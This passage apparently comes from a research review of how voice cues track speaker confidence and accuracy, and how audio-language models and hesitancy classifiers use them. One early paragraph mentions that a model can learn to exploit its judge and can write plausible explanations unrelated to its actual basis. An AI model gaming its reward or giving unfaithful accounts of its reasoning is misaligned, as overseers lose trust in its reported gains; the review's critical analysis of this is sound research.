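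A model can get better at recognising tone without getting much better at responding to it. On Expresso, adding emotion labels to PALLM's supervised training raised the accuracy of its labels from 41% to 74%, but the share of fitting replies rose only from 61% to 65%. Reinforcement learning then raised fitting replies to 77%, while label accuracy stayed at 74%. GPT-4o Audio scored 67.4% on replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro 66.1%. In a blind check of 100 examples, human raters approved 76% of PALLM's replies and 62% of the supervised version's.

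On RAVDESS, a collection of acted speech held out of training, the share of fitting replies rose from 36% to 48%. The full gain carried over to this new data, but more than half of the replies still didn't fit. Kim and colleagues did not report a test of general speech understanding, so any loss there is unknown.

Kim and colleagues argue that making the model explain itself forces it to rely on the voice. But the reward checked only the final label or reply, so a model could guess the mood from the words and then write a plausible sentence about low pitch. They also acknowledge that a model can learn to exploit its judge. A judge that works from sound could have the weaknesses that Miller and colleagues found in their audits. PALLM avoids these weaknesses by giving its judge the true emotion in writing, which requires labelled recordings.

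*ParaS2S* removes the need for labels at this stage. Separate models first convert the speech into a transcript and written notes on the speaker's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender. A text model then acts as the judge and scores the exchange from 1 to 5. To keep the models that write the notes from inferring emotion from the words, the researchers trained them on the same sentences spoken in several styles. With these notes, the judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with human scores, compared with 0.62 for a GPT audio model judging in a single step. The researchers then trained a faster model to imitate the judge and used its scores as the reward.

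They applied this to Kimi-Audio and tested it on requests that should receive different replies depending on the delivery, such as "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house" spoken happily or angrily. A system that replied only to a Whisper transcript scored 3.18 out of 5. Kimi-Audio scored 2.35 before training, 3.96 after supervised training and 4.38 after reinforcement learning.

On recordings of real people, supervised training brought the score to 3.71 and reinforcement learning to 4.16, so the improvement isn't limited to synthetic voices. On one of the two collections of real recordings, the supervised version scored slightly below the transcript system (3.31 against 3.41), and reinforcement learning raised its score to 3.93. The scoring judge is closely related to the one that supplied the reward, which could inflate the gains, but human raters confirmed the improvement.

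Reinforcement learning also needed fewer examples. A model that started with 20 hours of demonstrations and was then trained with reinforcement learning outperformed one with supervised training on 100 hours. Starting from five hours, reinforcement learning brought no improvement because the model rarely produced a reply good enough to reward.

The model kept most of its general ability, as measured by the spoken question-answering benchmark VoiceBench. The researchers attribute this to limiting supervised training to two passes through the data and penalizing the model for drifting too far from the original. When they ran more than ten supervised passes, the model began to give short answers even when asked for detail.

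## Confidence, accuracy and their traces in the voice

Suppose a developer trains a model so that its replies depend on the second witness's two-second delay and rising pitch. Whether the replies improve depends on what these cues reveal about the witness, who may feel unsure, be wrong, or neither.

### Feeling sure, sounding sure and being right

Felt confidence is how sure the speaker is, and researchers usually measure it by asking the speaker for a rating. Perceived confidence is how sure the speaker sounds to a listener. Accuracy is whether the speaker's statement is correct, which researchers can check when they know the true answer.

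A witness asked a man's age can answer "late sixties" at once and in a firm voice when the man was 52. If the witness pictures the man clearly and has no doubts, felt and perceived confidence are both high, but the answer is wrong. A witness can also be sure of an answer but sound doubtful because their pitch rises out of politeness.

A model that detects a firm voice is detecting roughly how confident the speaker sounds to listeners. Concluding from this that the answer is true is justified only if people who sound sure feel sure, and people who feel sure are right. Researchers have tested how far these assumptions hold by recording people whose answers they could check.

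Felt confidence and accuracy usually rise together, so a vocal cue to one looks like a cue to the other. In an invented example, people give 100 sure answers, of which 90 are right, and 100 unsure answers, of which 50 are right. They speak loudly on 70% of their sure answers and 30% of their unsure ones, whether or not the answers are right. Then 78 of the 140 right answers are loud (56%), compared with 22 of the 60 wrong ones (37%). A researcher who recorded accuracy but not confidence would conclude that loudness is a sign of a correct answer, although here it depends only on felt confidence. Comparing right and wrong answers within the sure group exposes the mistake, because 70% are loud in both. An experiment therefore has to measure confidence and accuracy for the same answers and analyze them together.

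### Answers spoken alone to a computer

Goupil and Aucouturier (2021), in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, recorded 40 people, mostly students, each alone in a room. A made-up word such as "bazin" flashed on a screen for 16 milliseconds, and a masking image followed after a short gap, which varied in length. Longer gaps made the word easier to see. The screen then showed two words, such as "bazin" and "bizan", and the participant said aloud which one had appeared, then rated how visible it had been and gave a confidence rating from 1 to 4. Discarding unclear recordings left 9,033 answers.

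They divided each recorded word into 20 equal time slices, measured pitch and loudness in each, and standardised the measurements by speaker and by word.

When people rated their confidence 3 or 4, their pitch tended to rise and then fall. When they rated it 1 or 2, it tended to fall and then rise. Confident answers were also longer (d = 0.37) and louder (d = 0.34), while average pitch did not differ reliably (d = 0.1). Here, Cohen's d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the 40 speakers' own differences, so it measures how consistent the effect was from person to person. If those differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.37 means that about 64% of people lengthened their confident answers.

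To separate confidence from accuracy, Goupil and Aucouturier included both in one regression, along with the length of the gap. Duration depended on felt confidence but was not reliably linked to accuracy. Loudness was reliably linked to accuracy (p = 0.007) but not to confidence (p = 0.21). Pitch depended on both in the first half of the word, but only on confidence towards the end. The loudness results do not show that the effects of accuracy and confidence differ, because one effect can be significant and the other non-significant without a significant difference between them.

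Wilschut, Sense and van Rijn (2026), in *Cognitive and metacognitive markers of memory retrieval performance in speech prosody*, looked for the same division in a memory task. Forty students, mostly Dutch or German, learned the English translations of 35 Lithuanian words. On each trial they saw the Lithuanian word, said the translation, and moved a slider between "uncertain" and "certain" before finding out whether they were right. This produced 5,186 usable answers. The table gives the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship.

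| Cue | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with felt confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Slope of the pitch late in the word | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Articulation rate (syllables per second) | −0.11 | −0.18 |

Correct answers were louder, and confident answers were slower and fell in pitch towards the end. Wilschut and colleagues compared three statistical models of these data. In the first, all three cues depended on the strength of the memory, and in the second, all three depended on confidence. In the third, loudness depended on memory strength, while pitch and speed depended on confidence. The third model fitted significantly better than the other two.

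A rough calculation shows how cleanly the cues divide between confidence and accuracy. Accuracy and felt confidence had a correlation of 0.39 in this experiment, so a cue that depended only on confidence should correlate with accuracy about 0.39 times as strongly as with confidence. For pitch slope, this predicts a correlation with accuracy of −0.05, and the observed value was −0.04. Likewise, if loudness depended only on accuracy, its correlation with confidence should be about 0.05, and it was 0.06. If articulation rate depended only on confidence, its correlation with accuracy should be about −0.07, but it was −0.11, so rate probably had some link to accuracy apart from confidence.

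Wilschut and colleagues suggest that people put less effort into saying a word they remember only weakly, which makes it quieter. Confidence would come slightly later, after the speaker has evaluated the answer, and would shape the end of the word. They also give a simpler explanation for the timing. English words tend to carry their stress early, where it adds loudness, while the pitch movements that mark the end of a phrase come last. A single mental process could therefore affect loudness and pitch at different points in the word.

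Another limitation of the vocabulary task is that a wrong answer is usually a different word from the right one, and some words are naturally louder or longer than others. Goupil and Aucouturier avoided this by standardising each word separately.

### Errors that the speaker did not notice

In the flashed-word experiment, pitch early in the word was higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, whether the speaker's confidence was high or low. Goupil and Aucouturier therefore tested whether a simple program could use the voice to distinguish correct from incorrect answers with the same confidence rating.

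For each new answer, the program found the five labelled answers most similar in pitch, the five most similar in loudness and the five most similar in duration. It then gave the new answer the most common label among these fifteen. Every test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers at each length of gap, so the program could not succeed by detecting how visible the word had been.

The score was an F-value, which combines the share of the program's positive labels that were correct with the share of true cases it found. Guessing scored about 50%.

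| Speaker's own rating | F-value for detecting accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 (fully confident) | 60.2% |
| 3 | 54.6% |
| 2 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 53.2% |
| All ratings | 54.5% |

Only the scores for ratings 3 and 4 were reliably better than chance. This makes some sense, because a person who saw nothing is still right half the time by luck, and a lucky guess would leave little trace in the voice. Detecting whether felt confidence was high or low, with accuracy held constant, worked about as well, at 56.3%.

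Goupil and Aucouturier conclude that a speaker's voice reflects accuracy beyond what the speaker knows about their own performance. A four-point confidence scale may be too coarse to establish that. Some people who rated an answer 4 were certain and others were nearly certain, and the certain ones were probably right more often. If the voice reflected only felt confidence, but in finer steps than the scale allows, the result would be the same.

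The scores also come from favourable conditions. The researchers split the answers at random rather than by speaker, so the program could compare each test answer with other answers from the same 40 people. They repeated the procedure 20 times on overlapping samples and treated the repetitions as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

Even a true accuracy of 60% would be of little use for catching confident errors, because such errors are rare. Suppose 90 of 100 fully confident answers are right, and a program correctly labels 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. It would flag 6 of the 10 errors along with 36 correct answers, so only one flagged answer in seven would be wrong.

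In *The sound of accurate recognition memory decisions* (2025), people studied faces and, tens of minutes later, picked the familiar one from two or four faces by saying "Number One", "Number Two" and so on. The spoken words had nothing to do with the faces, so differences in the voice could not come from wrong answers being unusual words. People gave correct answers sooner than incorrect ones, and spoke them faster, louder and at a higher pitch. Speech rate and the delay before speaking helped predict accuracy even after accounting for people's explicit confidence ratings.

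Pitch and loudness did not improve predictions of accuracy beyond what rate and onset time provided. An earlier conference abstract on the same task, *Predicting the Accuracy of Spoken Recognition Memory Judgments* by Barsegyan, Kantner and colleagues, had reported that loudness and rate each made a separate contribution. The team had not yet added onset time in that experiment, so part of the apparent contribution of loudness may be information that onset time also carries.

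The objection about coarse ratings applies here as well. A rating is a noisy measure of how sure someone feels, and onset time could make up for some of that noise without revealing anything the speaker doesn't know. Whether it does reveal more may not matter much to a developer, since the voice would improve on the rating in either case.

### Statements by eyewitnesses

People rarely speak to a computer in single words. In the eyewitness study by Gustafsson and colleagues, 51 witnesses spoke to an interviewer in whole statements that averaged 4.3 seconds. They first described a crime film in their own words and then answered questions. The interviewer took notes, read the details back at the end, and asked the witnesses to rate their confidence in each one from 0 to 100% in steps of 20. Coders compared the 3,344 statements with the film and marked 77% as correct.

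Confidence ratings were available for 2,428 statements. Three quarters of these ratings were 80% or higher, so the researchers also compared statements rated 100% with all the others. They used multilevel models to account for many of the statements coming from the same witness.

Statements rated more confident were louder (a correlation of 0.20), had shorter pauses (−0.20) and were faster (0.11). The largest correlation, 0.25, was with the relative energy around the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. Correct statements differed from incorrect ones in nearly the same ways. *Machine Learning Predicts Accuracy in Eyewitnesses' Voices*, an analysis of 3,337 statements from 51 testimonies, also ranked loudness and pause length among the best predictors of accuracy.

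Confidence and accuracy overlap, as one would expect from the invented example. Gustafsson and colleagues analyzed the two in separate models, so their results can't show which one the voice reflects. They suggest that both have a common cause. A strong memory comes to mind easily, which would make the witness feel sure and speak fluently.

The ratings also came later than in the laboratory tasks. The students with the slider rated each answer straight after giving it, but witnesses rated their statements only after the interview, when the interviewer read the details back. The typical interview lasted 11 minutes, and a witness who hesitated over the age might have become more or less sure of it by the end.

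### The cues side by side

The comparison also includes *Improving Adaptive Learning Models Using Prosodic Speech Features* (Wilschut, Sense and colleagues, 2023), which comes from the same group as the Lithuanian study and contradicts part of it. The researchers asked 44 Dutch students to learn the English translations of Swahili words and analyzed 7,334 spoken answers. They recorded accuracy but not confidence. In the table, a dash means that the study reported no result for that cue.

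| Cue | Flashed words (2021) | Lithuanian words (2026) | Swahili words (2023) | Eyewitnesses (2025) | Faces (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness | Louder when correct | Louder when correct, slightly louder when confident | Louder when correct | Louder when correct and when confident | Louder when correct |
| Speed | Slower when confident | Slower when confident and when correct | Faster when correct | Faster when correct and when confident | Faster when correct |
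| Course of the pitch | Rise then fall when confident, fall then rise when doubtful | Falls late in the word when confident | Rises more when wrong | Varies less when correct and when confident | – |
| Average pitch | No difference | – | No difference | No meaningful difference | Higher when correct |
| Delay or pauses | – | Shorter delay when correct and when confident | Shorter delay when correct | Shorter pauses when correct and when confident | Shorter delay when correct |

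The findings on loudness agree across all five studies. Pitch that rises towards the end goes with doubt or error in the three single-word experiments, which matches the intuition about "Late sixties?" The findings on delay are also consistent, and delay was a strong cue in the vocabulary tasks. In the Lithuanian experiment, its correlation with accuracy had a magnitude of 0.37, three times that of loudness. In the Swahili experiment, correct answers began about 1.5 seconds sooner than wrong ones.

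Speed and average pitch are the two rows where the studies conflict.

### Faster in some studies, slower in others

Findings about speed conflict partly because studies measure different things. Gustafsson and colleagues used the GeMAPS measure of voiced stretches per second, and their clips included any silence before the first word. Suppose both witnesses from the beginning of this report take one second to say "late sixties", which has three voiced stretches. The first answers at once, so the measure gives three per second. The second waits two seconds before answering, so the clip lasts three seconds and the measure gives one per second, even though both witnesses pronounce the words at the same speed.

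The experiments with single words left out this silence. Goupil and Aucouturier cut each word out of its recording and measured how long it lasted, and Wilschut and colleagues trimmed the silences before calculating the speaking rate. An eyewitness statement also has room for pauses between words, so a person struggling to remember will take longer to finish it. A single word has little room for hesitation, and a confident speaker may pronounce it more fully. Wilschut and colleagues suggest that the length of the utterance may explain why their confident speakers were slower, contrary to their prediction.

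Utterance length can't be the whole explanation, though. The Swahili experiment also used single words and trimmed the silences, yet correct answers were faster. They were also faster in the face experiment, where people said only two words. The two vocabulary experiments differ in several ways. In the Swahili one, for example, students heard a recording of the English word when they first met it, and they didn't rate their confidence after each answer. Neither difference obviously explains why the direction reversed, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

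Goupil and Aucouturier suggest that the trade-off between speed and accuracy plays a part. In a task that rewards quick answers, people may rush the ones they are unsure of, whereas in an unhurried task they may search their memory for longer. If so, what speed indicates depends on the speaker's goal, and a model can't learn a single rule for interpreting it. Goupil and Aucouturier recommend experiments that vary the time pressure systematically.

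Speaking speed was a weak cue even where it worked. When Wilschut and colleagues accounted for the delay before each answer in the Swahili data, speed no longer had a reliable link to accuracy, but loudness and pitch slope still did.

### The uncertain meaning of a high voice

The paper by Gustafsson and colleagues appears to contradict itself about average pitch. The text reports that witnesses spoke at a lower pitch when they were 100% confident, but the table of model comparisons shows no significant effect (p = 0.776). A second table gives a tiny but statistically significant correlation of −0.06 between pitch and confidence.

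The correlation pools the statements of all 51 witnesses, so it mixes differences between people with differences between one person's statements. If the 17 men, whose voices were lower, gave slightly higher confidence ratings than the 34 women, the correlation would be negative even if nobody's pitch changed with confidence. The multilevel model accounts for who was speaking, and in that model the effect disappeared. The sentence in the text probably describes the raw averages. The multilevel result is the relevant one for judging whether a particular witness sounds surer now than a minute ago, and it gives no reason to use average pitch.

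In the same study's multilevel model, average pitch was significantly linked to correctness (p = 0.007), but the size of the difference was effectively zero. With 3,344 statements, even a negligible difference can be statistically significant.

An earlier paper by the same group, *The Voice of Eyewitness Accuracy* (Gustafsson, Laukka and Lindholm, 2023), combined two studies and reported that correct answers had a higher pitch. The larger 2025 study did not replicate this, and its researchers conclude that pitch may not be a reliable cue. The face experiment did find the difference, so the effect may exist in some tasks.

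Averaging also discards the part of pitch that proved informative. Suppose one answer has the rise and fall of a confident answer, going from 120 to 130 Hz and back, and another has the fall and rise of a doubtful one, going from 127 to 116 Hz and back. Both average about 123 Hz. Goupil and Aucouturier think averaging is one reason earlier studies disagreed about pitch and confidence. They add that average pitch may be easier to control deliberately than the way pitch changes during an answer, so studies of actors or of people trying to persuade could give a distorted picture.

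### How small the effects are

Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of the variation in one that a linear relationship with the other accounts for. In the Lithuanian experiment, articulation rate had the strongest link to confidence of any voice measure, and it accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings. Loudness accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in accuracy. The largest correlation in the eyewitness study, 0.25, corresponds to about 6%.

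In the statistical model of the Swahili experiment's data, a typical answer had an 86.8% chance of being correct. The chance rose to 88.1% if the student spoke one standard deviation louder than usual and to 87.9% if they spoke one standard deviation faster. It fell to 83.5% if the pitch slope was one standard deviation steeper. These differences are real, but too small to identify individual wrong answers.

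In the Lithuanian experiment, the confidence people reported on the slider had a correlation of 0.39 with accuracy, more than three times the correlation between loudness and accuracy. An assistant that needs to know whether a user is sure can often ask. The voice is more useful where asking would interrupt, as in a learning program that would otherwise request a rating after every word.

Wilschut and colleagues argue that small cues can still be informative when combined over many answers from one person. Averaging reduces random noise, so if each answer gives a weak hint about how well a student knows a set of words, fifty answers give a much better one. But averaging can't show whether a particular answer is right, which is what an interviewer usually wants to know.

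In the flashed-word experiment, people who were better at the task had pitch contours that differed more between confident and doubtful answers, and between right and wrong ones, so the cue was weakest in the speakers who made the most mistakes.

### What laboratory speech leaves untested

In the flashed-word and vocabulary experiments, people spoke to a computer without a human listener. Goupil and Aucouturier did this deliberately, to show that the cues appear even when nobody is there to impress. In conversation, people can have reasons to sound more or less confident than they feel, as when a salesperson pitches a product or a junior employee corrects a manager. People can control their loudness, speed and pitch, and the experiments don't show how closely these cues still match felt confidence when they do.

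Loudness is the most consistent cue, but it is among the hardest to measure outside a laboratory because it depends on the speaker's distance from the microphone. The Lithuanian experiment gave every participant the same model of headset and kept the volume and that distance constant. Encouragingly, the eyewitness recordings still showed the effect, though they were made with a camcorder in an ordinary room. But the camera was on a tripod, so the distance probably varied little.

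Most of the studies also compared each answer with the speaker's own average, calculated from a whole session of recordings. Wilschut and colleagues point out that a live system doesn't have this history, and suggest testing whether the first few answers would be enough.

The speakers were a narrow group. In the flashed-word and vocabulary experiments, most were students in their late teens and twenties, and those in both vocabulary experiments spoke English as a second language. People can say an unfamiliar word slowly and quietly because it is hard to pronounce, however confident they are. The students also knew that software was transcribing them, so they may have pronounced words more carefully than they would with a friend.

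The most serious gap concerns people who are confidently wrong. Gustafsson and colleagues interviewed their witnesses straight after a film and analyzed only that first interview. They expect the vocal cues to become less reliable once a memory is distorted, and they recommend using them only for testimony given soon after the event. A leading question or a conversation with another witness can plant a false detail, and repetition can make it easy to recall. Asked the age of a man of 52, a witness with such a memory might answer "late sixties" promptly, loudly and with falling pitch. None of these experiments tried to mislead its speakers, so they don't show how often people with false memories would sound accurate.

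## Estimating a speaker's confidence by machine

An assistant can judge the second witness's confidence from the words of the answer, the delivery or both. If the witness says "I don't really remember, maybe late sixties", the doubt is clear from the words, and the two-second delay adds little. If the witness says only "late sixties", the delivery is the only evidence. A developer deciding whether to process audio needs to know what it adds to the transcript.

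### The comparison and the label

To measure what audio adds to a transcript, researchers can train three versions of a classifier, one on the transcript, one on the audio and one on both, and test them on the same recordings. The audio's contribution is the combined version's score minus the transcript version's score. The audio version's score alone can't show this. Suppose the transcript version is right 70% of the time, the audio version 65% and the combined version 70%. The audio contains information about confidence, but the transcript already had it. Many audio encoders also capture the words, so even the 65% may reflect what was said rather than how it was spoken.

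A classifier has to be tested on speakers it was not trained on. Otherwise it can learn to recognise a person who is usually unsure and score well without learning what doubt sounds like. Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011), in *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, point out that an earlier classifier of certainty, with an accuracy of 76.4%, had this advantage because its developers split the recordings at random into training and test sets.

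The result also depends on who rates the speaker's confidence. A classifier trained on speakers' own ratings learns to predict how confident they feel, while one trained on observers' ratings learns to reproduce the observers' judgments, including their mistakes. Because observers also hear the words, their ratings can make a transcript look more informative about the speaker's state of mind than it is. A speech coach may want observers' ratings, while a tutor usually wants to know whether the student feels sure.

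Neither label measures the model's confidence in its own answer, which can be high even when the model judges the speaker to be uncertain. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026) is about the model's confidence.

### Fixed sentences with varying certainty

Pon-Barry and Shieber varied speakers' certainty while controlling their words. They asked 20 native English speakers questions such as how to get from Harvard to the Silver Line in Boston. Speakers first studied an incomplete answer, "Take the red line to ___", for as long as they liked. They then pressed a key to see the options, "South Station" and "Downtown Crossing", and at a beep 1.5 seconds later read the whole sentence aloud with their choice. In other items, speakers chose the missing word in a sentence from options that included rare words such as "spoffish",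 so that even well-read people would sometimes be unsure.

The speakers in the 600 recordings answered in fixed sentences, so nobody could add "I think", and speakers who chose the same option said the same words with different degrees of certainty. After each answer, the speakers rated their certainty from 1 to 5. Five listeners, who didn't know the questions, rated how certain each recording sounded.

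The two ratings correlated at only 0.42. Speakers rated themselves 2.6 on average, and listeners rated them 3.5. In 41% of the recordings, the listeners' average was more than one point above the speaker's own rating, and in 8% it was more than one point below. Part of the gap may come from the task, because people reading a prepared sentence tend to sound fluent.

Pon-Barry and Shieber predicted the listeners' ratings from 20 measures of pitch, loudness and timing, testing each speaker with a model trained on the other 19 speakers. The model sorted recordings into certain, neutral and uncertain with 69.0% accuracy, against 56.3% for always choosing the most common class. Accuracy rose to 74.8% when they took some of the measures from the chosen word and some from the rest of the sentence. The strongest cue was the total length of silence, which had a correlation of −0.64 with how certain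 the speaker sounded, compared with 0.03 for average pitch.

They also built a baseline without prosody, which used the chosen word's length, frequency, part of speech, position and similar facts. It scored 51.0%, worse than always choosing the most common class, so the listeners' impressions must have come mainly from the voice. But this baseline didn't process the sentence as a language model would, and the fixed sentences contained none of the hedges that a language model would use. The experiment shows that a machine can detect certainty from delivery when the words don't express it, but not how much delivery adds when people choose their own words.

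A decision tree using the 20 voice measures also predicted the speaker's own rating, reduced to certain or uncertain. It was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 63.7% for copying the listeners' judgment and 52.3% for always choosing the more common answer. The listeners, however, had been asked a different question.

A tutoring program can often check whether the answer is correct, which gives it another clue to the speaker's confidence. The table shows how often speakers rated themselves uncertain, depending on whether they were right and how they sounded.

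| Answer | How the speaker sounded to listeners | Speaker felt uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Uncertain | 84% |
| Wrong | Certain | 65% |
| Right | Uncertain | 46% |
| Right | Certain | 24% |

Speakers were about 40 percentage points more likely to feel uncertain when their answer was wrong than when it was right, and about 20 points more likely when they sounded uncertain than when they sounded certain. Predicting how they felt from correctness alone was accurate 72.5% of the time, better than predicting it from the voice alone. Adding listeners' judgments and the voice measures raised accuracy to 75.3%, though a live system would have no panel of listeners.

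The second row matters most for a tutor. In this experiment, about two thirds of the people who gave a wrong answer in a firm voice felt unsure, so a program that treated such answers as firmly held misconceptions would usually have misjudged the student.

### Hesitancy in people's own words

In 2026, several teams tried to detect hesitancy in people speaking in their own words. They used data from *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change* (2025), which contains 1,427 webcam videos, averaging 27 seconds, of 300 people in Canada answering seven questions about their behaviour. Ambivalence means both wanting and not wanting to do something, such as give up smoking, and hesitancy is reluctance to commit. The dataset combines them into one label, present or absent. Being torn about quitting differs from being unsure of a man's age, but they share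 many signs, including pauses, hedges and self-corrections.

Three behavioural experts assigned the labels from the full videos. González-González, Belharbi and colleagues (2026) note in *Multimodal Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Personalized Digital Health Interventions* that these annotators relied heavily on language, which partly explains the transcript's high scores below. The participants did not rate themselves, so the data can't show whether they felt hesitant.

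The standard split has 778 videos for training, 124 for validation and 525 for testing, with no person in more than one group. The usual score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two answers. An answer's F1 is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is the share of the classifier's uses of that answer that are correct and R is the share of that answer's true cases that it finds.

The system in *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition with Bidirectional Audio–Text Cross-Attention* (Gu, Luo and Guo, 2026) found 258 of the 318 hesitant test videos but also wrongly flagged 86 of the 207 others. Its F1 was 0.780 for "hesitant" and 0.624 for "not hesitant", for a macro-F1 of 0.702. Always answering "hesitant" would give a macro-F1 of 0.377.

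### How the systems combine words and voice

With so few training videos, most teams froze most or all of the weights in large pretrained encoders and trained a small network to combine the encoders' outputs. These teams combined the outputs in different ways.

Bekhouche, Telli and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Multimodal Fusion for Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition*, looked for a mismatch between what people say and how they say it. They reduced the transcript, the audio and the video each to a vector of 768 numbers, and gave the classifier these vectors and the absolute differences between each pair, such as |t − a| for text and audio. Cheerful words in a strained voice should make some of those differences large.

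Gu and colleagues used cross-attention, in which each word's vector takes in a weighted mix of the audio vectors, and each audio vector takes in a weighted mix of the word vectors. The vector for "maybe" can then reflect the strained voice in which it was spoken. In *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition via Cross-Attention and Gated Fusion*, Berhili, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026) applied cross-attention between text, audio and face, then multiplied each result by a learned weight that can reduce the influence of an unreliable input.

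Ryumina, Markitantov and colleagues (2026), in *Team RAS in 11th ABAW Competition*, started from the text and let the other inputs adjust it:

z = t + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + g₃d₃

Here, t is the text vector, d₁ to d₃ are adjustments calculated from the audio, face and scene, and each g is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the video.

The choice of method may matter less than these designs suggest. Kumar, Mishra and Lone (2026), in *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition*, changed only the step that detects conflict. The score was 0.717 with absolute differences and 0.712 without the step. Retraining a single model from three random starting points moved its score between 0.677 and 0.727, so chance alone produces larger differences.

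### The score without the voice

The table shows macro-F1 with different inputs. A dash means that the team reported no such run.

| Team and test videos | Text | Audio | Text and audio | All inputs, including images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bekhouche and colleagues, 124 validation videos | 0.737 | 0.523 | 0.736 | 0.746 |
| González-González and colleagues, single video frames | 0.550 | 0.466 | 0.559 | 0.550 |
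| Berhili and colleagues, test videos | 0.666 | 0.628 | – | 0.758 |
| Ryumina and colleagues, 525 public test videos | 0.721 | 0.693 | – | 0.741 |
| Ryumina and colleagues, private test videos | 0.742 | – | – | 0.782 |

In the two studies that ran the full comparison, adding audio to text changed the score by −0.001 and +0.009, both far smaller than the variation between random starting points. On the test videos, Bekhouche and colleagues' model scored 0.700 with only its text branch and 0.690 when they blended in the branch with all three inputs.

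The voice may explain part of the larger gains in the last column, but those teams added images at the same time. Some of the totals are also uncertain. Berhili and colleagues report 0.758 in their results and 0.739 in their conclusion. *Team LEYA in 10th ABAW Competition* (Ryumina, 2026) reports a rise from 0.700 with the best single input to 0.833 with all four, but Berhili and colleagues list the same system at 0.714. The two figures for the full system probably differ because they come from different videos.

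Ryumina and colleagues got much better results from audio alone than Bekhouche and colleagues did. Ryumina's team also trained its audio model on the experts' notes about when each episode of hesitancy occurred, which may have helped the model find a few seconds that reveal hesitancy in a long answer.

Adding explicit measurements of the voice has not helped so far. In *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition*, Martins, Pisaia and colleagues (2026) added 18 measures of pauses, speech rate, pitch, loudness and voice quality to a system that already used text and audio, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.705 to 0.636. They suggest that the measures were noisy in short windows and partly repeated information the system already had. Their final system, which also used many features of the wording, came third in the 2026 competition using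 no images. They never ran it on the transcript alone, so it is unclear how much the audio contributed.

Kumar and colleagues plausibly attribute the strength of text to the direct questions participants answered about their habits, since people who feel torn usually say so. The finding therefore applies less well to very short answers, such as a witness's two-word reply, which leave no room to hedge.

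Bekhouche and colleagues found that their text-only model predicted hesitancy too often, because people in interviews hedge even when they aren't torn. Its F1 was 0.804 for hesitant videos and 0.670 for non-hesitant ones. Adding audio, which might have corrected this, raised the F1 for non-hesitant videos only to 0.683. Adding video as well raised it to 0.716.

### What the transcript had already lost

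"Transcript only" can mean different things, because speech recognisers clean up what people say. Kumar and colleagues found a filler word in only 7% of the dataset's Whisper transcripts. But a deleted "um" still leaves a gap between the timestamps of neighbouring captions. They calculated 16 measures from the timestamps and transcript, including the length of the gaps and whether one came just before a word like "but".

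They then trained a simple classifier on each type of input and scored it by average precision, which measures how well it ranks hesitant videos above the others. Random ranking would score about 0.61.

| Input | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Transcript, through a text encoder | 0.811 |
| Eleven measures of hesitant wording, such as hedges and repeated words | 0.800 |
| Audio, through an encoder trained on emotion | 0.764 |
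| Timing from the caption timestamps | 0.718 |
| 28 standard measures of pauses, pitch, loudness and voice quality | 0.666 |
| Audio, through a general encoder | 0.606 |

The timestamps were more useful than the standard voice measures, and getting them required no analysis of the sound. A developer interested in pauses could therefore start by passing the timestamps to a text model. However, the timestamps added little to a strong system. When Kumar and colleagues included them in their final combination of models, average precision rose by 0.003 and macro-F1 did not improve.

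### Audio-language models on the same videos

Most of this evidence comes from purpose-built classifiers. Two studies used the same dataset to test general models that accept sound, but neither isolates the effect of the voice.

González-González and colleagues tested AffectGPT, a language model specialised in emotion, which receives audio and images of the face. Without further training or a transcript, it scored between 0.293 and 0.377, depending on the wording of the question. Answering "ambivalent" every time would also score 0.377. With the transcript in the prompt, AffectGPT scored between 0.602 and 0.646, and fine-tuning raised this to 0.723. The researchers did not run it on the transcript without the sound, so the audio's contribution to the higher scores is unknown.

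In *Nuanced Emotion Recognition Based on a Segment-based MLLM Framework Leveraging Qwen3-Omni*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni, a 2025 model that takes in sound and video. They cut each video into clips of up to five seconds, asked the model whether each clip showed ambivalence or hesitancy, and counted a video as positive if any clip did. Three versions of the model were right 81.9%, 79.8% and 65.3% of the time, and a majority vote among them reached 85.1%.

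That is well above the 72.2% accuracy of Gu and colleagues' system, so a large model can probably get more out of these videos than a small network on frozen encoders. But Qwen3-Omni's input was video of the face and audio that included the words. Tang and colleagues report no runs without the audio or with only the transcript, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from detecting hesitation in the voice or from understanding the sentences better.

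### The argument for using the voice

A developer who wants to use a speaker's voice to judge whether an answer is correct relies on five premises:

1. The voice tracks how confident the speaker feels.
2. Confident speakers are more often right.
3. The words don't already convey the speaker's confidence.
4. The link between voice and confidence holds for this speaker.
5. The model uses the cue.

A health coach that only wants to notice reluctance can do without the second premise, because there is no correct answer to check.

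A speaker's voice is only loosely related to how confident they feel. In Pon-Barry and Shieber's recordings, listeners' impressions had a correlation of 0.42 with the speakers' own ratings, and a program that estimated felt confidence was 66% accurate, compared with 52% for guessing. Pauses are the strongest cue, but they have other causes too. *CALM-AH* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2026) mentions thoughtfulness, turn-taking and faults in the recording.

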